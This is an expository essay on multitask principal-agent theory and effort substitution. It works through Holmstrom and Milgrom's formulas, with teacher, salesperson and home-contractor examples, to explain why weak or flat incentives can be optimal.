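# Effort substitution in multitask principal-agent models and the case for weak incentives

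## Pay, effort and the puzzle of weak incentives

In economics, a principal-agent model describes delegated work. The principal wants something done and sets the reward. The agent chooses how to do it, and the principal cannot observe that choice directly. The two might be an employer and a saleswoman, a homeowner and a builder, or a school district and a teacher. The standard version of the model gave the agent a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Tying pay strongly to the measured tasks may then draw effort away from the unmeasured ones, which economists call effort substitution. Under some conditions, the best contract therefore pays little or nothing for measured results.

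Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute of the time over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and to take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests leave out (curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing well) and to drill the narrow skills that the tests cover. These critics argued that a fixed wage with no bonus would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a 1989 newspaper story about a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

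The critics can grant that test scores measure something real, that basic skills are worth having, and that teachers would respond to the money, and still conclude that it is best to pay nothing for higher scores. In the older theory, which has a single task, it is essentially never best to pay nothing for a result that one values, can measure, and could get more of by paying. A few lines of algebra show why.

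### The one-task model

The agent chooses an amount of effort t, which has a cost C(t), the sum of money that would just make up for the tiredness, boredom and lost time. Each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. The marginal cost C′ is the cost of the next bit of effort, and C″ is the rate at which C′ rises. The principal's gain from the work is B(t). In the simplest case B(t) = t, so a unit of effort is worth one unit of money.

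The principal sees only measured performance, x = t + noise, where t is effort and the noise is luck, with mean zero and variance σ². The contract is linear and pays a wage of s + bx, where s is a salary and b is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. A flat wage means b = 0. When b = 1, the agent keeps everything an extra unit of work brings in, like a shopkeeper who owns the shop. Incentives are low-powered when b is well below the marginal value of the measured work.

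What keeps b below 1 is that the agent dislikes risk and the principal does not mind it. A bonus makes pay depend on luck as well as effort. If r stands for the strength of the agent's dislike, then under the usual assumptions (normally distributed noise and a utility function of exponential form) a risky wage is worth its average less a risk premium of ½rb²σ². Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the rest of the derivation in three lines, which in the present symbols run:

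- Value of the deal to the agent: s + bt − C(t) − ½rb²σ²
- Expected profit of the principal: t − bt − s
- Total surplus, the sum of the two: t − C(t) − ½rb²σ²

The salary does not appear in the last line because it only moves money from one party to the other. Both parties therefore do best to choose the bonus rate that maximizes total surplus and use the salary to divide it, whatever their bargaining strength.

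The principal cannot simply order the right t, though. The agent works up to the point where the next bit of effort costs exactly what it earns, C′(t) = b. Now raise b a little. Effort rises at the rate 1/C″, and each extra unit adds 1 − b to the surplus, since it is worth 1 and costs the agent b. Against that, the risk premium grows at the rate rbσ². At the best bonus rate the gain and the loss balance, (1 − b)/C″ = rbσ², and therefore

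b = 1 / (1 + rσ²C″).

The bonus rate falls when the agent is more averse to risk, when luck affects the performance measure more, and when the marginal cost of effort rises more steeply. When marginal cost rises steeply, a higher bonus rate adds risk to the agent's pay but produces little extra effort. If a unit of effort is worth B′ to the principal instead of 1, B′ replaces the 1 in the numerator.

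Suppose a saleswoman's effort costs her C(t) = ½t², in thousands of dollars, so C″ = 1, and let r = 0.5 and σ² = 0.5. The formula gives a bonus rate of b = 1/1.25 = 0.8. She supplies 0.8 units of effort, which produces $800 and costs her $320. The risk she bears costs the equivalent of another $80, leaving a surplus of $400. With b = 1 she would work harder, but the surplus would fall to $375 because the added cost of risk exceeds the net gain from her extra effort. With b = 0 she would make no effort and there would be no surplus. If the standard deviation of luck doubles, the variance rises to 2 and the best bonus rate falls to 0.5.

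The linear contract needs defending because it is not the best one in the model just described. Gibbons cites a 1974 result by James Mirrlees that a step contract, which pays a good wage above some low bar and a very bad one below it, can come close to providing both full incentives and full insurance. The agent almost always collects the good wage but works to avoid the bad one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) defended the linear contract in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* by letting the agent act many times and see the running total. Under a step contract, such an agent has no reason to keep working once the month's total has cleared the bar. Under a constant bonus rate, the next sale always earns the same bonus, and with their assumptions about utility and noise, the best contract is linear in the final total.

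Those assumptions are strong, and Gibbons thinks the paper matters less as a proof that contracts should be linear than as a warning that people game nonlinear ones. Walton and Carroll place the 1987 result in a longer line of work showing that a finely tuned nonlinear contract suits an agent with few possible actions, but that an agent with many will find a way around it. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the linear model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit that they stretch it beyond those cases.

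### Far less incentive pay than the theory predicts

The formula always gives a b above zero, so no finite amount of noise or risk aversion makes a flat wage the best contract. For b to fall even to 0.05 in the saleswoman's case, the variance would have to be 38 instead of 0.5. This remains true if people do some work willingly without a bonus. Their willingness changes how much effort the principal gets at b = 0, but the trade-off between extra effort and extra risk stays the same. The one exception is when even the first bit of effort is unpleasant. A small bonus then produces no effort, and the principal may do best to ask for no work and pay no bonus. But the agent in that case does nothing, unlike most people on a salary.

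Yet fixed wages are common, which Holmstrom and Milgrom call a puzzle for the theory and illustrate with fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain a royalty of at most 10 per cent of sales, and so in effect earned a commission of 90 per cent or more. The manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the one-task formula, a bonus rate of 0.9 requires rσ²C″ to be about 0.11, and a rate of 0.05 requires it to be 19. Managers may well be more risk-averse than franchisees, but since the restaurants are otherwise much alike, risk aversion would have to differ by a factor of about 170 to explain the gap, which is unlikely.

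Prendergast (1999) surveyed the field in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* and found considerable evidence that people respond to pay for performance, which is evidence against the idea that firms avoid bonuses because bonuses do not work. She found much less evidence that firms design contracts the way the theory predicts.

The formula also implies that pay should depend less on results where results are noisier, but the evidence gives this little support. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected studies of company executives, of which three showed this pattern, three showed the opposite and five showed no significant relation. All three of the sharecropping studies he lists found that farmers keep a larger share of the crop where returns are riskier. Franchising, too, is more common in riskier settings. Prendergast argues that firms delegate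 decisions when they do not know what the agent should be doing, and then have little choice but to pay for output. In his example, a construction company pays its project manager in Canada a salary with a small bonus, because head office knows the business there. In Armenia, where head office does not know the business, it ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

None of this refutes the mechanism. In the laboratory experiment reported in *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives* (Chowdhury and Karakostas, 2019), people playing the principal cut piece rates as risk rose and offered fixed wages instead. Risk seems to affect incentives as the formula predicts when an experimenter can hold other things constant, but something else seems to outweigh it in actual firms. Prendergast's own account, which may offer a clue to what that is, holds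 only where output measures are good, and can reverse if uncertainty also makes it easier for a manager to doctor the accounts.

### Rewarding A, while hoping for B

Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied why some transactions take place inside firms and others between them, had generalized the contrast between the two kinds of restaurant. Markets use high-powered incentives, in which each business keeps its own net receipts, while firms use low-powered ones, mostly salaries. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2018) defines markets partly by their strong incentives and limited command and control, and firms, or hierarchies, partly by their weak incentives and greater use of command and control.

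Williamson (1985) argues in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that a firm cannot copy the market's incentives and also keep the advantages of common ownership. In his example, a company buys an owner-managed supplier and lets the former owner keep collecting the division's net receipts. Because he no longer owns the machines, he runs them hard, puts off maintenance and leaves the repairs to his successor. The company can send inspectors, but nobody had to pay for inspectors while he owned the machines. The former owner is also at risk, because the company now controls the prices at which his division sells to the rest of the firm and the costs that the accountants charge to it, and can use either to reduce his receipts. Both sides therefore have reason to prefer that he receive a salary.

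Net receipts reflect how the machines are run but not how they are maintained, so there are two tasks and only one is strongly rewarded. This explanation does not depend on risk aversion. Management writers had noticed the same problem earlier. Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975) drew its examples from politicians, soldiers, doctors, professors and the directors of orphanages, among others. Kerr largely blamed a fascination with simple, countable standards and a tendency to focus on the visible parts of a job at the expense of the rest.

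Gibbons describes some later cases. Division managers at Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earning more than the year before, produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance. Mechanics at Sears, who earned commission on the repairs customers authorised, talked customers into unnecessary repairs until California moved to close the company's auto-repair business in the state. The Heinz scheme had a problem with its shape as well as its measure, because the bonus jumped at a threshold, which invites gaming. The Sears case is harder to blame on the shape of the scheme, since the commission rewarded authorised repairs while Sears also needed its mechanics to give honest advice.

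Gibbons admits to some embarrassment that the one-task model cannot even express Kerr's title, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B." The model assumes that measured performance differs only by luck from what the principal cares about, so it has an A but no separate B.

### When tasks compete, and for what

Once there are two tasks, the shape of the agent's cost function decides how a reward for one affects the other. Let t₁ be effort on a measured task, one whose result can enter the pay formula, and t₂ effort on an unmeasured task, one whose result cannot. A simple cost function that covers the possibilities is

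C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂,

in which the marginal cost of the second task is t₂ + k·t₁. The number k is the cross-partial derivative of C, usually written C₁₂, and its sign is what matters.

If k is positive, the tasks are effort substitutes, meaning that more effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. A warehouse worker will find a careful stock count harder after a morning of lifting crates, though the change of work may be some relief. If k is negative, the tasks are effort complements, and more effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. A courier who has already driven to a village to deliver parcels can collect returns there with little extra effort. If k is zero, effort on one task does not affect the marginal cost of effort on the other.

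When k = 1, the cost becomes ½(t₁ + t₂)² and depends only on total effort, so the tasks are called perfect substitutes. A translator with two equally difficult documents is close to this case, because an hour spent on one is as tiring as an hour spent on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case for most of their applications because they see the agent as allocating time and attention.

The discussion so far concerns the agent's cost of effort, C. Whether tasks are complements or substitutes in the principal's benefit, B, is a separate matter. A car owner wants both the engine and the brakes to work and gets little good from either alone, so the two repairs are complements in B. They are substitutes in C because they compete for the mechanic's hours. The reverse can also happen. A salesman who has written to a customer can telephone with little further preparation, but the call may add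 little to what the letter has already done.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that their formula for the best bonus rates contains the cross-partials of the agent's cost, C, but not those of the principal's benefit, B. The benefit enters only through the value of one more unit of each task. This makes sense because the agent responds to pay and personal cost, while the benefit goes to somebody else. Both sides of the dispute over teachers wanted pupils to have basic skills and curiosity. The result shifts their argument to whether an hour of drilling for the test makes it harder or easier for the same teacher to teach the rest, a factual question that neither side had quite asked.

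## How a bonus on one task changes effort on another

Suppose a teacher earns a bonus b₁ for each unit of measured performance in basic skills and, for the moment, a bonus b₂ for each unit of measured performance in reasoning. Her efforts on the two are t₁ and t₂. Luck averages out, so she expects a salary plus b₁t₁ + b₂t₂, and her effort costs her C(t₁, t₂). She adds effort to each task until the next bit costs as much as it earns:

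b₁ = C₁ and b₂ = C₂.

Here C₁ is the marginal cost of effort on the first task when effort on the second is held fixed, and C₂ is the equivalent for the second task. The equations extend the rule C′(t) = b from the one-task model, but C₁ may depend on t₂ and C₂ on t₁, so the teacher has to choose both efforts together. Holmstrom and Milgrom call this the incentive constraint. The principal chooses the bonus rates but has to accept the efforts that follow. The equations hold only if the teacher puts some effort into both tasks.

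### How efforts respond to bonuses

If b₁ rises slightly and b₂ stays fixed, the teacher puts more effort into drilling basic skills. When the tasks are effort substitutes, each extra unit of t₁ raises C₂ by C₁₂, so C₂ now exceeds what her last unit of effort on reasoning earns her. She cuts t₂ until the two are equal again. Each unit she cuts lowers C₂ by C₂₂, so she gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on reasoning for every unit she adds to basic skills. If C₁₂ is negative, the extra t₁ lowers C₂ and she increases t₂ instead.

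For any number of tasks, the calculation uses a matrix. Arrange the second derivatives of C in a square table, [Cᵢⱼ], which describes how every marginal cost changes when any effort changes. Since the agent sets marginal costs equal to bonus rates, the inverse of this matrix describes how every effort changes when any bonus rate changes. With two tasks, and with D standing for C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂², a small rise in b₁ has these effects per unit:

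- on t₁: C₂₂/D
- on t₂: −C₁₂/D

D is positive because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that C is strictly convex, which roughly means that extra effort becomes increasingly costly whatever mix of tasks the agent increases. The first effect is therefore always positive. The second has the opposite sign to C₁₂, so unmeasured effort falls when C₁₂ is positive.

With two tasks, the sign of C₁₂ determines the direction of the response, but the economics lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) warn that this link can fail with three or more. Suppose the teacher also marks essays and runs a debating club. Let C₁₁ = C₂₂ = C₃₃ = 1, with cross terms of 0.6 for drilling and marking, 0.6 for marking and debating, and 0.2 for drilling and debating. All three pairs are substitutes in cost, yet inverting the matrix shows that each unit of bonus on drilling reduces marking by 1.25 units and increases debating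 by 0.42. The time she saves on marking makes the club easier to run, and this outweighs the small extra burden from drilling. A school district that considered only whether drilling and debating compete would therefore predict the wrong sign for the change in debating.

### The best set of bonus rates

As in the one-task model, the best bonus rates are those that maximize total surplus. An extra unit of effort on task i adds Bᵢ to the benefit, where Bᵢ is the marginal value of that effort, and adds Cᵢ to the cost. The agent has already set Cᵢ equal to bᵢ, so the net gain is Bᵢ − bᵢ. At the best bonus rates, the gain from the efforts that a small rise in any bonus would bring about just equals the added cost of risk:

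[Cᵢⱼ]⁻¹(B′ − b) = rΣb.

Here b is the list of bonus rates, B′ is the list of marginal values, r is the agent's risk aversion, and Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of the luck in each measure. Multiplying both sides by [Cᵢⱼ] and solving for b gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula,

b = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′,

in which I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. If the tasks do not interact in cost and the luck in one measure is independent of the luck in the others, the formula splits into separate one-task formulas, bᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rσᵢ²Cᵢᵢ). The principal can then set each bonus without thinking about the rest of the job.

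Once tasks interact, the best bonus on one depends on how well the principal can measure the other. Suppose two tasks have equal value, B₁ = B₂ = 1, with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5 and rσ² = 1 for the first measure, and only the noise in the second measure varies. The best bonus on the first task is 0.50 if the second measure has no noise, 0.40 if it is as noisy as the first, and 0.33 if its variance is four times as large as the first's. If the principal cannot measure the second task at all, the best bonus on the first is 0.29.

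*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), explains why even a perfectly measured task should earn less than its full value when it competes for effort with a poorly measured one. In one example, a firm can count a salesperson's sales exactly but can judge the salesperson's effect on its reputation only roughly, from customer feedback. If the two tasks did not compete, the firm would pay a commission equal to the full value of a sale, because a perfect measure exposes the salesperson to no risk. At that commission, the effort behind the last sale costs the salesperson as much as the sale is worth, so the two parties together lose nothing if it isn't made. But because customer feedback is noisy, the firm sets the bonus for reputation below its full value, and a little more effort there would be worth more than it costs. When the tasks compete, a slightly lower commission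 on sales produces some of that effort, or lets the firm get the same effort with a smaller and less risky bonus for reputation. In the numerical case above, where the second measure is perfect, the best bonus on the second task is 0.75 instead of 1.

Holmström concludes from this that a principal can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by paying for whatever rough measure of it exists or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it for the agent's effort. When no measure exists, the principal can only pay less for the competing tasks.

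### One measured and one unmeasured task

Return to the teacher and assume that the district can test basic skills but has no usable measure of reasoning. The second bonus is then zero, and a single bonus rate b remains. Raise it slightly. Effort on basic skills rises at the rate C₂₂/D, and each unit brings a net gain of B₁ − b. Effort on reasoning falls at the rate C₁₂/D, and each unit lost costs the district B₂. The teacher saves nothing from that reduction at the margin, because without a bonus she was already working on reasoning up to the point where C₂ = 0. The risk premium grows at the rate rσ²b. Setting the gain equal to the losses gives

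(B₁ − b)C₂₂/D − B₂C₁₂/D = rσ²b,

and solving for b gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for this case:

b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The general formula leads to the same result as the variance of the second measure grows without limit. (Some machine-read copies of the 1991 paper have lost the square on C₁₂ in the denominator. The derivation shows that it belongs there.)

The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The teacher gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of reasoning for each additional unit of drilling, and each unit of reasoning is worth B₂. In the one-task formula, the numerator was B₁.

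The change in the denominator raises the best bonus rate somewhat. C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ replaces C″, and it is smaller than C₁₁ whenever the tasks interact. An agent who can adjust a second task responds more strongly to a bonus on the first, so the principal gets more measured effort for the same amount of risk. With substitutes, however, the displacement in the numerator usually lowers the best rate by more than the denominator raises it.

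To use the formula, a district needs both B₂ and the rate of displacement, which concern the work it cannot measure. It has to guess them unless a researcher estimates them in a one-off study, for example by sitting in on lessons. Such a study might be possible even if the district could not write these observations into thousands of contracts.

### A worked example

Let the teacher's cost of effort be

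C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂).

This is the cost function from the previous section with t₁ + t₂ subtracted, so that she finds the first part of the work worth doing for its own sake. Both C₁₁ and C₂₂ equal 1, and C₁₂ = k. Let a unit of either effort be worth 1 to the district, and let rσ² = 1. The formula becomes

b = (1 − k)/(1 + 1 − k²).

To find the teacher's efforts, set her two marginal costs equal to b and zero, so that t₁ + kt₂ − 1 = b and t₂ + kt₁ − 1 = 0. Solving these for four values of k gives:

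| k | Best bonus rate b | Each effort under a flat wage | Measured effort at the best b | Unmeasured effort at the best b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.86 | 2.00 | 3.14 | 2.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

When k = 0, the answer is the same as in the one-task model, and the bonus does not change unmeasured effort. When k = 0.5, a bonus of 0.29 raises effort on basic skills from 0.67 to 1.05 and lowers effort on reasoning from 0.67 to 0.48. The district accepts this loss because total effort still rises, from 1.33 to 1.52, and it values the two kinds equally. After accounting for the added cost of effort and risk, total surplus rises from 2.00 to about 2.10.

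That gain is small, and a district that set the bonus too high could easily lose it. If the district ignored reasoning and used the one-task formula, it would pay a bonus of 0.5 and get less than half of the gain. If it paid the full value of basic skills, b = 1, the teacher would put 2 units of effort into drilling and none into reasoning, and surplus would fall to 1.50, which is lower than under a flat wage.

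If the test of basic skills were perfectly accurate, or the teacher did not mind risk, rσ² would be zero. The one-task formula would then give a bonus of 1, but the best bonus here would still be only 1 − k, or 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that their results do not depend on risk aversion, whereas the older reason for weak incentives does.

When the tasks are complements, a bonus for teaching basic skills also raises effort on teaching reasoning, which the district cannot measure. The best bonus is 0.86 at k = −0.5 and 1.32 at k = −0.8. Once k falls below about −0.62, the best bonus exceeds the value of the measured work itself, because it also improves the teaching of reasoning.

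### When the formula gives a negative bonus

If reasoning is worth three times as much as basic skills (B₂ = 3), the formula becomes b = (1 − 3k)/(2 − k²), which is negative once k exceeds one third. At k = 0.5 the best bonus is −0.29, so the district would fine the teacher for good test results even though it values them. The fine lowers her effort on basic skills from 0.67 to 0.29, raises her effort on reasoning from 0.67 to 0.86, and increases total surplus from 3.33 to 3.43.

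Schools do not fine teachers for higher test scores, and one likely reason is that a teacher can lower scores without changing how she teaches, for example by telling pupils to leave the last page blank. A salesperson fined for each sale could leave sales off the books. An agent who can do this without effort or penalty will lower the measure as far as possible and then divide her effort as she would under a flat wage, so the district would gain nothing from the fine. It would have to choose a bonus rate of zero or more, and the best such rate is zero because surplus falls steadily as b rises from −0.29.

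Holmström mentions that the optimal contract in a one-task model can also pay less for higher output, and that Robert Innes (1990) avoided this by making the same assumption, that the agent can destroy output.

Without this assumption, the formula gives a bonus of exactly zero only by coincidence. With k = 0.5, for instance, B₂ would have to be exactly 2. If the agent can lower the measure freely, a zero bonus is best whenever B₁ is at most B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, meaning that a unit of measured effort displaces unmeasured effort worth at least as much. Small changes in the numbers then leave the best bonus at zero.

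This conclusion holds even if the test measures the teacher's effort on basic skills perfectly. With k = 0.5 and B₂ = 3, the numerator is still 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the district should still pay nothing for test results. This limits Holmström's (1979) informativeness principle, under which a contract should use any signal that adds information about what the agent did. *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016), the background paper for the prize Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, notes that the principle's advice on pay holds only where effort has a single dimension.

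### Why the formula contains cross terms of cost but not of benefit

The second derivatives of C, including the cross term, describe how the agent changes her efforts when the bonus changes. For small changes in effort, the value to the principal is just B₁ times the change in t₁ plus B₂ times the change in t₂.

The cross term of B can still affect the best bonus indirectly, because the marginal values B₁ and B₂ depend on the efforts the agent chooses. In the worked example they were fixed at 1. Suppose instead that the benefit is B = 2√(t₁t₂), so that basic skills and reasoning are each of little use without the other. Both marginal values are again 1 when the two efforts are equal. With k = 0.5, though, a bonus shifts effort towards basic skills, which lowers the marginal value of basic skills and raises that of reasoning. At the best contract B₁ is about 0.83 and B₂ about 1.20, and the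 bonus is 0.13 instead of 0.29.

A principal who needs both tasks done therefore has reason to pay a lower bonus, but this need alone doesn't justify removing it. If k = 0 and the benefit is still 2√(t₁t₂), the best bonus is 0.42, not far below the original 0.50. With no cross term in C, the numerator is B₁, which is positive as long as the measured work has any value. The best bonus can be zero or negative only if the tasks are substitutes for the agent.

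### Why some unpaid effort is necessary

A bonus can draw effort away from reasoning only if the teacher already puts effort there without being paid for it. In the worked example, she does so because of the term −(t₁ + t₂). Under a flat wage with k = 0.5, she gives 0.67 units of effort to each task, or 1.33 in total. Holmstrom and Milgrom state in a footnote that they assume teachers teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. In the one-task model, this willingness to work without extra pay had no effect on the best bonus.

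Removing the term −(t₁ + t₂) does matter when two tasks compete. The marginal cost of reasoning becomes t₂ + 0.5t₁, which is positive for any effort, so the teacher does no work on reasoning whether the bonus is high, low or zero. The formula for one measured and one unmeasured task no longer applies, because it requires some effort on both. There is no effort on reasoning for the bonus to reduce, so the best bonus is 0.5, as in the one-task case.

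We can find how much willingness is enough by replacing the term with −m(t₁ + t₂), where m is the value to the teacher of her first bit of effort. In the example, m was 1. As m falls, she does less of both tasks under a flat wage, but her efforts respond to a bonus as before. The best bonus stays at 0.29 until m drops below about 0.39, then jumps to 0.5. At that point, so little effort on reasoning remains that the district does better to give it up and pay for basic skills as if they were the whole job. A low bonus therefore benefits an employer more when staff care about the unmeasured work than when they would neglect it anyway.

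Complementary tasks do not depend on this willingness in the same way. With k = −0.5 and no term for willing effort, the teacher would do neither task without a bonus. With one, she does half a unit of reasoning for each unit of basic skills, because work on basic skills brings the marginal cost of the first bit of reasoning below zero. The best bonus is still 0.86.

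## When a flat wage is the best contract

Home-remodelling contracts seldom tie the builder's pay to the completion date, although delays are common and can severely disrupt a household. Commercial construction contracts often do, so such clauses are feasible. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to how well the buyer can measure the rest of the job. Commercial work is more standardized, and a commercial buyer can specify and check quality, while a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. (They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would void a deadline clause.) In their model of the remodelling case, the best bonus is exactly zero. The formula for one measured and one unmeasured task gives zero only by coincidence, or when the agent can freely spoil the measure.

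### The home contractor

Let t₁ be the effort that the contractor puts into finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, perhaps with some error. Let t₂ be his effort on care and advice, which she cannot measure. The model makes four assumptions:

- The two tasks are perfect substitutes, so his cost C(T) depends only on total effort, T = t₁ + t₂.
- He works willingly up to some total t̄ above zero, the unpaid effort level. His cost is lowest at t̄, and every hour beyond it needs a reward.
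- When two ways of dividing his effort suit him equally well, he follows the homeowner's wishes.
- The homeowner values both tasks, but the job is worth nothing to her without care, however punctual it is: B(t₁, 0) = 0.

Proposition 1 of the 1991 paper states that the best linear contract is then a flat wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof compares three cases.

When the wage is flat (b = 0), the contractor supplies t̄ and does not care how he divides it, so the homeowner tells him her preferred division. Total surplus is B at that division minus C(t̄), and B is positive because some of the effort goes to care.

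**If b is above 0**, an hour on the schedule takes the same effort as an hour on care and pays him more, so he moves every hour to the schedule and the benefit falls to zero. Surplus is then −C(T) minus any risk premium. This cannot exceed −C(t̄), because his cost is lowest at t̄.

If b is below 0, the contractor loses money by being punctual, so he spends t̄ on care and nothing on the schedule. The homeowner could get the same result under a flat wage by asking for it, without exposing him to risk. The flat wage therefore does at least as well, and better if she also wants some punctuality.

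The risk premium only makes the second and third cases worse, so the ranking holds even when the premium is zero. The size of the bonus does not matter either. If C(T) = ½(T − 1)², the contractor gives one unit of effort under a flat wage. A bonus of 0.01 raises total effort to 1.01 but leaves none of it for care.

The incentive constraint gives the same result more directly. An agent works on both tasks only if C₁ = b and C₂ = 0. When the tasks are perfect substitutes, C₁ = C₂, so b must be zero.

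Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this reasoning to factories, where piece rates are fairly rare and usually come with close checks on quality. They also apply it to people who divide their time between their own projects and a team's. If nobody can tell who contributed what to the team, rewarding individual projects draws people away from the team's work. For this reason, Holmstrom and Milgrom suspect that piece rates are particularly harmful in large hierarchies.

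### What each assumption contributes

The best bonus is exactly zero because the tasks are perfect substitutes. The teacher's cost function from the worked example, ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂), is the same as the contractor's at k = 1, apart from a constant. If the benefit is 2√(t₁t₂), which is zero without the unmeasured task, and rσ² = 1 as before, the best bonus falls from 0.13 at k = 0.5 to about 0.02 at k = 0.8 and about 0.005 at k = 0.9. It stays above zero for every k below 1, because an extra hour of measured work then displaces slightly less than an hour of equally valuable unmeasured work. But at k = 0.9 a homeowner would lose almost nothing by paying a flat wage, since the best bonus raises surplus by less than a tenth of one per cent. A bonus of 0.11 would be enough to end unmeasured work altogether.

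A flat wage loses its advantage if the worker makes no effort without a bonus, as in the teacher's case. The contractor then does nothing for a flat wage, and with a bonus he works only on punctuality, which is worthless by itself. A bonus of zero is still technically optimal, because no contract produces anything of value, but the homeowner would do better not to hire him. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their assumption that people do some work without a bonus departs from most earlier models, which treated all work as unpleasant.

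The case for a flat wage depends heavily on the assumption that the contractor follows the homeowner's instructions when he is indifferent between tasks. Suppose he slightly prefers an hour of careful finishing to an hour of rushing to meet the deadline, and the difference is worth d to him. Under a flat wage, he spends all his time on finishing and ignores the deadline. A punctuality bonus of exactly d makes him indifferent again and lets the homeowner direct him, so if d is small, the best bonus is d rather than zero. If he prefers rushing, a flat wage gets her punctual but careless work, and she would have to fine him for punctuality to get any care.

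This correction requires the employer to know the agent's preferences between the tasks. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employer who lacks this knowledge. One type of agent finds the first task less burdensome, the other finds the second less burdensome, and only the agent knows his type. They show that no linear pay scheme with known bonus rates can get both types to work on both tasks, even if the employer offers a menu of schemes. Their remedy is for the employer to commit to picking at random between two pay formulas, each of which favours a different task. A risk-averse agent then protects himself by working on both.

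The uncertainty exposes the agent to more risk, and the employer has to compensate him for it. Ederer and colleagues find that the remedy is not worth this cost if the agent is only mildly risk-averse or the employer has little need for balanced effort. The remedy also requires a measure of each task, which the homeowner lacks. She has to rely on the contractor being indifferent to how he divides his effort, and on his being willing to divide it as she asks when he is indifferent.

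### If the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential

The fourth assumption, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, is the least realistic, since a punctual but careless renovation is still worth something. Replace it with the benefit

B = √t₁ + w√t₂,

where w is the weight of the unmeasured task. Keep C = ½(T − 1)² and leave out risk entirely.

Under a flat wage, the contractor gives one unit of effort at no cost to himself. The homeowner does best by asking him to spend a share w²/(1 + w²) of it on the unmeasured task, which gives a surplus of √(w² + 1). Under any positive bonus, t₂ is zero and t₁ = 1 + b, so the surplus is √(1 + b) − ½b² for any w. Its maximum is about 1.10, at b = 0.42. The flat wage is therefore better when √(w² + 1) exceeds this maximum, which happens when w is above about 0.47.

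At that weight, the unmeasured task would receive 18 per cent of the effort under a flat wage and account for 18 per cent of the benefit. A flat wage can therefore be worth using to protect even a fairly small part of the job.

| Bonus rate b | Total effort | Surplus if w = 0.25 | Surplus if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
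| 1 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Surplus drops as soon as there is any bonus, then climbs to a second peak. A homeowner who experiments with small changes can therefore wrongly reject bonuses or wrongly keep one. If w = 0.25, any bonus below about 0.07 does worse than none, so trying a small bonus would persuade her that bonuses are harmful when a large one would be best. If w = 1 and she already pays a small bonus, each modest increase raises surplus until the bonus reaches 0.42. If she compared only nearby rates, she would stop there with a surplus of 1.10 and never learn that a flat wage yields 1.41.

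The threshold for w also depends on how much work the contractor does willingly. If the unpaid effort level falls from 1 to 0.25, the flat wage yields half as much as before, while the best bonus still yields 0.74. The flat wage is then better only if w exceeds about 1.10, so the unmeasured task must be worth more than the measured one. If the unpaid effort level is zero, then whatever the value of w, the flat wage yields nothing and the best bonus yields about 0.60.

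### Weaker incentives and zero incentives

Two conclusions are easy to confuse: that competing, unmeasured work is a reason to pay a lower bonus than the one-task formula recommends, and that it is a reason to pay no bonus.

A lower bonus is justified if the tasks compete for the agent's effort and the agent would do a worthwhile amount of the unmeasured task without being paid for it. Eliminating the bonus is justified only if either the tasks are perfect substitutes (or nearly so, if a negligible bonus counts as none), or the measured work displaces unmeasured work worth at least as much and the agent can lower the measure at will. A factory that finds that piece rates reduce quality has a good reason to cut the piece rate. To justify abolishing it, the factory would also need to know roughly how much quality it loses for each extra unit of output and what that quality is worth.

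Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves treat the case for a lower bonus as the general one. Perfect substitutes with two noisy measures show how a low bonus shades into none. The agent works on both tasks only if both pay the same rate, so an employer who needs both has to choose a single b, and the agent bears the luck in both measures. If a unit of well-divided effort is worth 1, C″ = 1 and the two kinds of luck are independent, the best rate is

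b = 1/(1 + r(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

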